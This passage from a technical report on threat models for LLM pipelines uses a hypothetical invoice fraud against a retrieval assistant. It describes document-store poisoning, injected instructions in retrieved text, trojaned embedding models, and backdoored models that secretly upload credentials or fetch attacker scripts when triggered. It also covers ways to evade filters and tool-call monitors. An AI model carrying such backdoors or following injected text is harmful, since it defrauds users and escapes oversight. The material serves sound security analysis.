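# Choosing the attacker in security analyses of LLM pipelines: poisoned data, trojaned components and white-box worst-case assumptions

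## What is a threat model, and what is an LLM pipeline made of?

In computer security, a threat model is a description of an attacker's goals, capabilities (what the attacker can send or change) and prior knowledge of the system. A claim that a system is secure, or that an attack breaks it, holds only under a particular threat model.

An LLM pipeline is a deployed system in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, works with other parts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists prompts, search components, memory stores, connections to outside tools, monitoring and human operators among these parts. The parts come from many suppliers, and much of the text that passes through them comes from strangers. Anyone who analyses the security of such a system has to decide which parts the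 attacker can access.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing to an official vocabulary for these decisions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a public draft of its successor (NIST, 2026), which concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as answering. The draft still classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, though NIST now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence. Comments close on 18 December, and the 2025 definitions stand until NIST finishes the new edition.

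### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Suppose a firm runs an assistant that answers staff questions from the firm's own files, and a clerk asks it which bank account to use when paying a haulier called Harlow Freight. An attacker wants the assistant to give the attacker's account instead.

Vassilev and colleagues call that kind of goal an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces output that serves the attacker. An attacker who wanted the assistant to stop working would be seeking an availability breakdown, and one who wanted to read Harlow's contract would be seeking a privacy compromise. For generative AI they add misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026) separates targeted attacks, which aim at chosen questions, from untargeted ones, which make answers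 worse in general. The Harlow fraud is targeted, so a test that measured average accuracy over thousands of questions would probably miss it.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do. In the NIST vocabulary, an attacker with query access can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. An attacker with resource control can alter documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while it runs. Training data control means adding or changing the examples a model learns from, and model control means changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training.

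What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. A fraudster may have studied every weight of a freely downloadable model and still be unable to alter the copy on the firm's server. A bookkeeper at a supplier may be able to get an invoice into the firm's files without knowing that a model will process it.

The threat model should be stated before testing, because otherwise two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same claim. Suppose a firm claims that "our assistant is secure against poisoned documents". One tester emails the firm a single false invoice, sees the assistant return the correct account number, and reports that the claim is true. Another plants fifty false invoices, each tuned against the exact search model that the firm uses, and reports that the claim is false. Neither tester has made a mistake, because the claim didn't specify how many documents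 the attacker may plant or what the attacker knows.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. The evidence for a defence is therefore mostly a record of failed attacks, and readers can conclude little from it unless they know who the attackers were and what means they had.

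### One question on its way through the pipeline

The Harlow assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant material in a store and passes it to the language model along with the question. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) breaks the basic process into eight steps, from the user's query to the finished response, and real deployments add more. At each step it helps to identify who supplies the part and who can write to it, because they are often different people.

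The clerk supplies the query. Only staff can do this on an internal system, but anyone, including an attacker, can query a public chatbot. Even an honest clerk may paste in an email from a stranger, who could be an attacker.

An embedding model converts the query into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The same model has already converted every document in the store. Firms commonly download an embedding model that a laboratory or company has published, or pay to use one over the internet. The publisher can therefore alter the model. So can anyone who tampers with the file on its way to the firm, or an employee with the right access to the server, but not someone who only sends in invoices.

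The retriever compares the query's vector with the documents' vectors and returns the closest few. Tran and colleagues write this as

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the query, D the store, Dᵢ each document in it, E the embedding model, σ a similarity score and k the number of documents to return. If k is five, a false invoice in sixth place has no effect on the answer, so the attacker has to get a document into the store and also get it ranked. The comparison itself is search code from a software library or a database vendor, and those suppliers and the firm's engineers can change it. Papers often use "retriever" for the search code and the embedding model together; Arzanipour and colleagues give ColBERT and Contriever as prominent examples.

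The document store is the easiest part of the pipeline for outsiders to get into. The firm assembles it, but the invoices and emails in it come from suppliers, and other pages may come from Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Tran and colleagues describe the realistic level of access here as insert-only: the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. The Harlow fraud might need only one invoice in Harlow's name with a new account number.

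Some systems store information in a knowledge graph, either instead of plain documents or alongside them. A knowledge graph is a network of entities and the relations between them. One link might connect "Harlow Freight" to "account ending 4471". If software builds the graph from documents, anyone who can write a document can also indirectly write to the graph. A graph-based pipeline may also include a graph encoder, a neural network that turns the retrieved part of the graph into vectors for the language model. Whoever trains the encoder sets its weights, and someone who can only edit the graph cannot change them.

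A reranker, if the firm uses one, scores the shortlist again more thoroughly and reorders it. It is typically another model from an outside supplier, and the people who can alter it are the same sort who can alter the embedding model. Tran and colleagues leave the reranker out of their threat model and treat reranking as a stage at which defenders can demote suspicious documents. That is reasonable for organising a survey, but an analyst who assumes that the reranker is clean should state that assumption.

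The prompt template is fixed text with gaps for the question and the retrieved documents. It usually includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as "answer only from the documents supplied". The firm's developers write the template, perhaps starting from an example in a software library. Outsiders normally cannot edit it, but they can supply text that fills its gaps. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. An instruction hidden in an invoice, for example, reaches the model through the same channel as the firm's own instructions.

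Then the language model writes the answer. In their survey, Tran and colleagues write this as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the language model, P is the instruction prompt and y is the response. Many applications rely on the same few language models. Some developers offer theirs only as an online service; others publish the weights, which the firm or a third party may fine-tune (train further for a narrower task) or extend with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Anyone in that chain can change how the model behaves, and people who write its training data can do so less directly. Vassilev and colleagues mention that an attacker may be able to buy web domains that a published training set links to, and replace their content.

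Filters check what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. The firm may write simple rules itself or use a vendor's classifier, which is often a language model too. Whoever maintains the rules or the classifier can alter them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can also be attacked, and that their failures may coincide with those of the model they monitor.

Many assistants also keep a memory between conversations. The firm or a vendor supplies the storage, but the pipeline writes the entries from whatever has passed through it. An attacker may therefore not need direct write access. Tran and colleagues note that queries alone can be enough to put a malicious record in an agent's memory. A false account number stored there could reappear next month, even after the firm had found and deleted the invoice.

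Tools let the system act, for instance by searching the web, opening a file or making a payment. The firm builds some and takes others from outside vendors. Whatever a tool returns goes back to the model as text, so a web-search tool lets the author of any page it finds put text into the model's input. The tool's supplier also writes a description that helps the model choose when to call the tool. Anyone writing a careful threat model has to decide whether that description counts as data or as part of a component. If the pipeline includes a payment tool, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong transfer without a clerk checking it first.

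Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by this kind of access. Their external-content adversary controls web pages, PDFs or emails that the system may later retrieve. Their supply-chain adversary can tamper with model files, software packages or plug-ins, and their insider has privileged access to prompts, data stores or model versions. One person can take on several roles, such as an ordinary user who later poisons a public page. Much of what follows depends on whether the attacker can change only external data while every component is clean (the "frozen" setting) or controls at least one component before the victim adopts it (the "trojaned" setting).

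### Knowledge, hidden behaviour and success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the weights. The fraudster has a copy of every model the firm runs and can work out in advance where a given invoice will rank. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and say that analysts make it mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. Making this assumption has an older justification in cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a fraudster who has only a login to the assistant. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system. For example, the fraudster may know which public embedding model the firm uses but not which language model writes the answers.

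Authors use these labels loosely. For Vassilev and colleagues, white-box means full knowledge. For Arzanipour and colleagues, "full or partial access to the model internals" is enough, and they treat knowledge of the data separately, so an insider who can inspect the weights may never have seen a document. Tran and colleagues include the ability to fine-tune or modify the model, so their term covers capability as well as knowledge. This last difference matters most, because a white-box attacker under Vassilev and colleagues' NIST definition may be unable to alter any component. The label can also vary by component within one attack. For example, an attacker may have full knowledge of the retriever but only query access to the language model.

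An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If the firm's filter removes any passage that addresses "the assistant", the adaptive fraudster writes "Harlow Freight changed banks in March" instead. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "adaptive" for an attacker who submits many queries and adjusts to the replies, and who may know nothing about the defence at first.

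A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which can be a word, entity or pattern. For example, an embedding model might rank documents normally until a query names the haulier "Harlow Freight", and then put the attacker's invoice first. In the NIST glossary, the term for the trigger is "backdoor pattern", and "trojan", meaning a malicious modification to a model, is interchangeable with "backdoor". But a backdoor can also work with an unmodified model. In the test-time backdoors that Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker plants documents that the retriever returns only when the query contains the trigger.

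"Poisoning" is also ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack in their glossary as one that interferes with a model during training. RAG researchers use "corpus poisoning" to mean planting documents in the store of a system whose models are already trained, which counts as resource control in the NIST scheme. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the word alone insufficient, since what is poisoned may be training data, a document store, a tool description or a memory.

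Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. If testers put the Harlow question in 100 different wordings and the attacker's account number comes back 87 times, the ASR is 87%. The rate depends on whether testers count the false invoice reaching the top five, the wrong number appearing in the answer, or money moving. For an attack that works through that invoice, the rate can only stay the same or fall at each stage, because the language model may ignore the document and a filter may catch the reply. A backdoor also needs to be measured on queries without the trigger, because it isn't hidden if the behaviour appears on every query.

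## How does poisoning external data differ from controlling a component?

The attacker in the Harlow fraud sends the firm a false invoice but does not alter its software, which is called the frozen setting. In the trojaned setting, an attacker might instead publish an altered embedding model and wait for the firm to download it. Both terms come from *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of pipelines that use knowledge graphs, but the definitions extend easily to other pipelines.

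### The two settings as optimisation problems

The pipeline's answer to a query q is f(q; θ, D), where θ is the parameters of all its components and D is its external data. "Parameters" here means anything that fixes how a component behaves, including model weights, code and the wording of the prompt template. θ⁰ is the clean version of θ. The attacker's changes d to the data turn D into D ⊕ d, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as "add up to five invoices and delete nothing". T is the set of queries the attacker wants to affect, such as every wording of the Harlow question. The function s(y) is 1 if the answer y is what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise.

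A frozen attacker's problem is then:

max over d ∈ Δ of [ mean over q ∈ T of s( f(q; θ⁰, D ⊕ d) ) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the ASR. The attacker chooses data to push it up, and θ⁰ stays fixed throughout.

A trojaned attacker's problem has one more thing to choose:

max over θ′ ∈ C and d ∈ Δ of [ mean over q ∈ T of s( f(q; θ⁰[c ← θ′], D ⊕ d) ) ]

Here c is the component the attacker controls, C is the set of versions of it the attacker could supply, and θ⁰[c ← θ′] means the clean parameters with only those of c replaced by θ′. In both settings the attacker usually wants answers to ordinary queries to look normal, which adds the constraint that at most a small share κ of the answers to queries outside T may differ from the clean pipeline's.

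Studies of the trojaned setting differ in what Δ contains. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the attacker can write to the graph as well as supply the component. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes the weights of a tool-using model but does not control the deployment, the user's prompts or the victim's monitoring. Δ then contains only the option of changing nothing, so the attacker chooses only θ′.

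This affects any claim that trojaned attackers are "stronger". If both attackers have the same Δ and C includes the clean version of the component, the trojaned maximum can't be lower than the frozen one, because the trojaned attacker can always leave the component unchanged. That argument fails if the trojaned attacker can't write to the data.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

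Neither formula includes the attacker's knowledge, which determines how close the attacker can get to the maximum. A white-box attacker can work out in advance where an invoice will rank, and can use the model's gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output) to improve the wording. A black-box attacker has to try candidates on the live system, or tune them on a substitute model and hope they also work on the live one.

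Like Tran and colleagues, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) use labels that mix knowledge with control. Their *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model, the training process and the training data. Its black-box attacker can influence the model only indirectly, for example by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that photographs of them end up in a training set. A fraudster who has a copy of every model the firm uses but can only send in invoices fits neither description and has to go into a grey-box category with many quite different attackers.

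Keeping the two questions apart gives a grid with four cells:

| | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | A fraudster with copies of the firm's models rewrites one invoice until it ranks first for the Harlow question, then sends it in. | A supplier's bookkeeper sends in an invoice with a new account number and knows nothing about the models. |
| **Trojaned** | An engineer who knows the whole pipeline installs an altered embedding model on the firm's server. | A stranger uploads an altered embedding model to a public site and doesn't know who will download it or what they will connect it to. |

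The literature has examples of all four cells. Lyu and colleagues cover both white-box cells, since their attacker knows the retrieval method, the graph encoder and the language model in each setting. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the frozen black-box cell, in which a vendor hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. The SilentCall publisher belongs in the trojaned black-box cell, although "black-box" there can only describe the attacker's knowledge of the rest of the pipeline, because anyone who trains a component has its weights.

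An attacker who knows more than another with the same capabilities can do at least as well. If the engineer in the bottom left cell can also add invoices, she has everything the other three attackers have. But a white-box frozen attacker and a black-box trojaned attacker can't be ranked, because each can do something the other can't. The stranger can train the embedding model to favour any document containing a certain odd phrase whenever a query names Harlow Freight, but can't get a document with that phrase into the firm's store. The fraudster can get a document in and work out where it will rank, but the fraud fails if the clean model puts five genuine invoices above anything the fraudster can write. A firm that tests its assistant against one of these two attackers therefore learns little about how it would fare against the other.

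The harm an attacker can do with a component alone, without poisoned data, also depends on the component. The SilentCall model needs no planted document, because it itself issues the command to upload the user's credentials. An altered embedding model can only reorder the documents it finds. If those documents are all honest, the worst it can do to the clerk is something like ranking an old Harlow invoice, from before a genuine change of bank, above the current one. An attacker who controls only the embedding model may therefore achieve less than a bookkeeper with one false invoice.

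### Timing

An attacker who trojans a model usually has to finish before the victim starts work. Once the altered model is on a public site, the victim decides whether to adopt it, whether to train it further, and which documents, tools and filters to connect it to. In the notation above, θ′ becomes U(θ′), where U is any further training the victim does, and the attacker has to guess both U and D in advance.

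The altered component first has to pass the victim's acceptance tests. Pallakonda and colleagues trained their models to behave normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026, and then to add the upload to whatever tool call the user had asked for. The models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% without it. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about six points below their original. A downloader might notice that drop but could easily attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

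Testing often misses a backdoor because few test queries contain the trigger. If a fraction ε of queries contain it, the chance that m independent queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−εm). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to reduce that chance to η. If one test query in 100,000 names Harlow Freight, a 95% chance of meeting the trigger takes about 300,000 queries. Even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers, m queries have at most an mε chance of including a trigger that is effectively random. Real triggers may be easier to guess, and a cautious firm could ask about each of its largest suppliers by name. If the tester can inspect the weights, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in the tests, but the tester needs samples from real use and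 a probe that recognises the hidden state.

Further training may also overwrite the attacker's backdoor. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a step to their trojaned attack that adjusts the component so that the backdoor tends to survive training on the victim's own task. The attacker also faces a deployment they didn't design. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks tool calls before they run. It caught every malicious call in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the tests didn't measure how well the monitor would handle varied payloads.

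Some attackers who trojan a component keep partial control over it after release. A company that offers its embedding model as an online service can change the model whenever it likes. An attacker can also design a backdoor to allow later changes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to download and run a script from a fixed web address, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time.

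An attacker who can only poison external data can keep adding to it for as long as the source stays open. If a fraudster's first false invoice ranks sixth in retrieval, they can send another, and if a filter starts removing invoices that contain a certain phrase, they can leave that phrase out of the next one. The defender can also keep making changes, and switching to a new embedding model can make a carefully tuned invoice ineffective.

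Cleaning up after an attack is easier in the frozen setting. The firm can delete a false invoice in a minute, though another may arrive the next day. Zingg and colleagues point out that there is no comparable way to patch an LLM. Fine-tuning and "unlearning" methods don't remove unwanted behaviour reliably, and retraining from scratch is expensive. A firm that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model will probably have to replace it.

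### Data that a developer later trains on

Suppose an attacker posts text on the web, and a developer later includes it in a language model's training data. The attacker has only written data, as in the frozen setting, but the model's weights no longer match the clean ones. The new weights are θ′ = A(D_train ⊕ d), where D_train is the training data, d is the attacker's text and A is the developer's training procedure. The attacker can reach only the θ′ that A produces from some choice of d, which is far less freedom than a publisher has. A threat model should list this case separately, because it violates the frozen setting's requirement that the weights stay clean and fits the trojaned setting poorly, since the attacker never holds the component.

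Surveys don't always distinguish poisoning external data from controlling a component. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) discusses training-data poisoning in the same paragraph as PoisonedRAG, an attack that changes no model weights. PoisonedRAG plants five malicious documents per target question in a document store and succeeds more than 90% of the time.

Researchers used to assume that such an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering every size, were trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard rule of thumb. At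 that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained at half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger.

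The backdoor counted as working if adding the trigger to 300 test prompts raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it was trained on. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the initial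 training on large amounts of text, survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they noted that more complex behaviours might need more data.

Hu and colleagues (2026) address both gaps, and their results suggest that 250 documents isn't a general figure. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned (about 500,000 documents), and then used only clean data to train each model to act as a command-line agent. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the attack succeeded if the model issued the command that downloads the attacker's script. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model issued it at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents,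 the success rate was zero for every combination of model size and trigger they tried.

These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who wanted only gibberish and measured it before any later training. Planting an exact command that has to survive three further stages of training is harder. Success may also depend on more than the number of poisoned documents. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave Hu and colleagues a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model with a larger training set. Each figure comes from a single training run, and their repeated runs varied widely, so the difference could be noise.

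Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were nearly half of the data. Once the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the models usually began to make the malicious call without the trigger, which would reveal the backdoor. A publisher who writes the whole fine-tuning set can easily include at least 750 poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones, but an outsider who contributes a few examples to someone else's set may not be able to.

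An outsider also has to get the text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work for comments posted on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live sites. They also tested only one openly published set of filters, so another developer's figure could be quite different.

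They also trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction tuning. The smallest model they tested kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size, so it's hard to say in general whether a larger model helps this attacker.

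The percentage of training data that is poisoned does matter for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They didn't measure backdoors. An analyst should therefore state the attacker's budget as a number of documents for backdoors, and as a share of the training data for general loss of quality.

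### Passages altered after retrieval, and poisoned memory

An attacker may also change text after the retriever has found it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studies an attacker who can rewrite retrieved passages before they reach the prompt, but can't modify the language model, the embedding model or the index, and can't affect which passages the retriever returns. This attacker doesn't need to get a passage into the top five, and can see what the retriever returned before deciding what to write.

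Fasolino tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with three passages per question, using simple rules to swap names, change numbers or insert a "not" in the passages. Among questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed on 0.4% with no passages altered, and on 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% with one, two and three altered. These figures come from only 37 distinct questions, and they overstate how often an attacker would get a chosen answer, because refusals also counted as failures. With all three passages altered, the model repeated the false detail in only 15.2% of cases.

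Whether this attack is frozen or trojaned depends on how the attacker gets in. Fasolino mentions a document store that someone edits in place, a compromised cache, and a formatting step that rewrites passages. Editing the store changes only data, so the setting is frozen. If the formatting code is malicious, the attacker controls a component and the setting is trojaned, even though every model in the pipeline has its original weights. A compromised cache could fit either setting, depending on whether the attacker changed its contents or its code.

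Researchers similarly disagree about how to classify poisoned agent memory. Pallakonda and colleagues list it among attacks that leave the weights fixed. Hu and colleagues group it with attacks that need access to a later stage of the pipeline, which an ordinary person posting on the web doesn't have. They can both be right, since the first classification depends on what the attack changes and the second on who can make the change. By the definitions used here, poisoned memory is frozen as long as the pipeline only reads the entries back as text. If the firm later fine-tunes its model on saved conversations, the same entries become training data. Memory also makes the difference in timing less clear, because a stored entry can outlast the attacker's access, as a backdoor in a published model does.

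In doubtful cases, an analyst can check whether every component is identical to its clean version when the target query arrives. If so, the setting is frozen, regardless of how the attacker's text entered the pipeline.

### Four adversaries, from user to developer

Zingg and colleagues instead classify attackers by their position relative to the organisation that develops the model. Their scheme has four adversaries, and the last column of the table below classifies each one in this report's terms.

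| Adversary | What the attacker can change | What stands in the way | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time adversary | The attacker's own prompts, or content that the model will read while serving someone else | No access to the model's development | Frozen for planted content; neither for the attacker's own prompts |
| External model poisoner | Public text that developers may collect, or a copy of the weights that the attacker redistributes | The attacker doesn't know whether anyone will collect the text, and has to trick users into taking the copy for the original | Training-data poisoning for the text; trojaned for the copy |
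| Malicious insider | Some of the training data, code or weights | Code review, data audits, access limits and tests before release | Trojaned |
| Malicious developer | All the training data, the training process and the released weights | The model has to pass audits and seem normal to users | Trojaned |

The top two rows each combine people with quite different capabilities. The first includes both a user who changes only q to try to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions and a vendor who changes D to plant instructions for other people's shopping agents. The second includes both someone who posts on a forum and someone who uploads altered weights to a fake download page. If an analyst writes only "external poisoner" in a threat model, readers can't tell whether the attacker can set the weights directly.

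The scheme is more useful for choosing defences. A firm can catch a poisoned redistributed copy by comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. That check does nothing against an insider or a malicious developer, because the published hash is then the hash of the poisoned file. Publishing the training data and code doesn't help much either. Training the same model twice on the same data doesn't produce identical weights, and few organisations could afford to try, so outsiders can't confirm that the weights came from the published data. Zingg and colleagues note that even if someone finds a backdoor in that data, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, since the developer may have collected it from a stranger's website.

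Zingg and colleagues wrote the scheme for a single language model. A pipeline has several components from different suppliers, so an analyst has to apply the scheme to each one separately. The publisher of the firm's embedding model could be a malicious developer of that component but is an outsider to the others, while the firm's own staff develop the prompt template.

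## What does Kerckhoffs's principle require of an LLM pipeline?

Analysts who assume that an attacker knows the whole pipeline often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable secret key. An LLM pipeline has no clearly designated key as a cipher does, so an analyst who applies the principle has to decide what, if anything, serves as one.

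Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what the attacker knows. An enemy who captures a cipher machine can study it, but doing so doesn't alter the machines still in use. The principle can therefore justify assuming a white-box attacker in the frozen setting, but it gives no reason to assume that the attacker controls a component.

### Where the principle comes from

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Under the other four, the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, usable by telegraph, portable and easy to use.

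Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the system's physical parts, such as tables, code dictionaries and devices, not the key. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. He argued that even if every clerk was honest, the enemy could capture a copy in any battle. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. An army needs a long time to replace every copy of a dictionary but only a moment to choose a new keyword, so cryptographers confine secrecy to the key. But Kerckhoffs warned that an army on a long campaign shouldn't count on being able to change even its keys.

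The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle a mathematical form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, describes a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key:

E = Tᵢ M

where M is the message, i the key and E the encrypted text. He assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. If the family has only one member, the enemy can simply reverse it, so all the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have used.

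Shannon expected readers to object that real enemies often don't know the system. He replied that assuming they do is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out. He added that an analyst can count any part of the system the enemy doesn't know as part of the key. If the enemy doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type becomes the first part of the key, with a probability for each type.

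A large number of possible values also doesn't guarantee that a secret is safe. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are usually enough to determine the message, because they reveal so much about the key.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers, recommending what they called "open design" (the relevant page is reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 computer security course, *CSE 127*). Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Outside reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

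### Two conditions for an acceptable secret

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain how the principle applies to machine learning. They were writing about image classifiers and similar models, for which researchers kept proposing defences that others soon broke. They advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but generally only if it meets two conditions:

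- **Replaceable:** the defender has an efficient way to generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
- **Non-extractable:** an attacker who can query the system can't learn anything about the secret from its answers.

A defence may use random numbers drawn afresh each time the model runs, provided that the analyst assumes the attacker knows their distribution. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a defence that adds the same secret vector v to every output. If the model's normal output for an input x is g(x), the attacker sees y = g(x) + v and recovers the secret as v = y − g(x). The defender could easily replace v, but the attacker could find the new vector with one query.

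Several parts of the Harlow assistant could serve as a secret:

| Candidate | Replaceable? | Non-extractable? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording is, but the instructions mostly have to stay the same | No, for most models |
| Model weights | Only at great expense | Not fully, since every answer shows something of how the model behaves |
| Detector threshold | Yes, but with few usable values | No, if the attacker can see what the detector blocks |
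| Delimiter drawn for each request | Yes, automatically | Yes, if it expires before the attacker can use it |
| Access credential | Yes | Yes, if the model never sees it |

Suppose the firm's filter gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above a secret threshold. The firm has few thresholds to choose from, because a low one blocks genuine invoices and a high one lets nearly everything through. If the usable values run from 0.70 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01, there are only 21. An attacker who can compute the scores and see which documents the filter blocks can find the threshold in at most five tests by halving the range each time. Drawing a new threshold for each document helps little, because the attacker can aim for a score below 0.70.

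A delimiter is a string that marks where the retrieved documents begin and end, so that the model can tell them from its instructions. If the string is always the same, an attacker who learns it can write a false end marker in an invoice, followed by malicious instructions. If software instead generates the string from 128 random bits for each request, an attacker who plants a guess in advance has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right. An agent that calls the model several times per request needs a new string for each call. Otherwise an attacker could use a malicious web page to make the model reveal the string in one call, then use the string in the next.

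How much such a secret contributes depends on whether the attack needs it. Let S(d, k) be the attack success rate when the attacker plants data d and the secret is k. Then:

max over d of [ mean over k of S(d, k) ] ≤ mean over k of [ max over d of S(d, k) ]

The attacker on the left has to write the invoice without knowing k, while the attacker on the right knows k and can write a different invoice for each value. The difference between the two sides is the protection the secret provides. It is large if the attack works only with a forged end marker. But if the model also follows instructions between genuine markers, the two sides are equal and the secret gives no protection. Only tests on actual models can therefore show how much a delimiter helps.

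An access credential, such as the password that a payment tool sends to the bank, is the closest thing in the pipeline to a cryptographic key. The firm can cancel and replace it. If ordinary software holds the credential and never passes it to the model, an attacker can't extract it by questioning the assistant. However, a fraudster doesn't need to steal the credential if they can use a false invoice to get the assistant to pay the wrong account, because the assistant will make the payment with its own valid credential.

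### The system prompt as a secret

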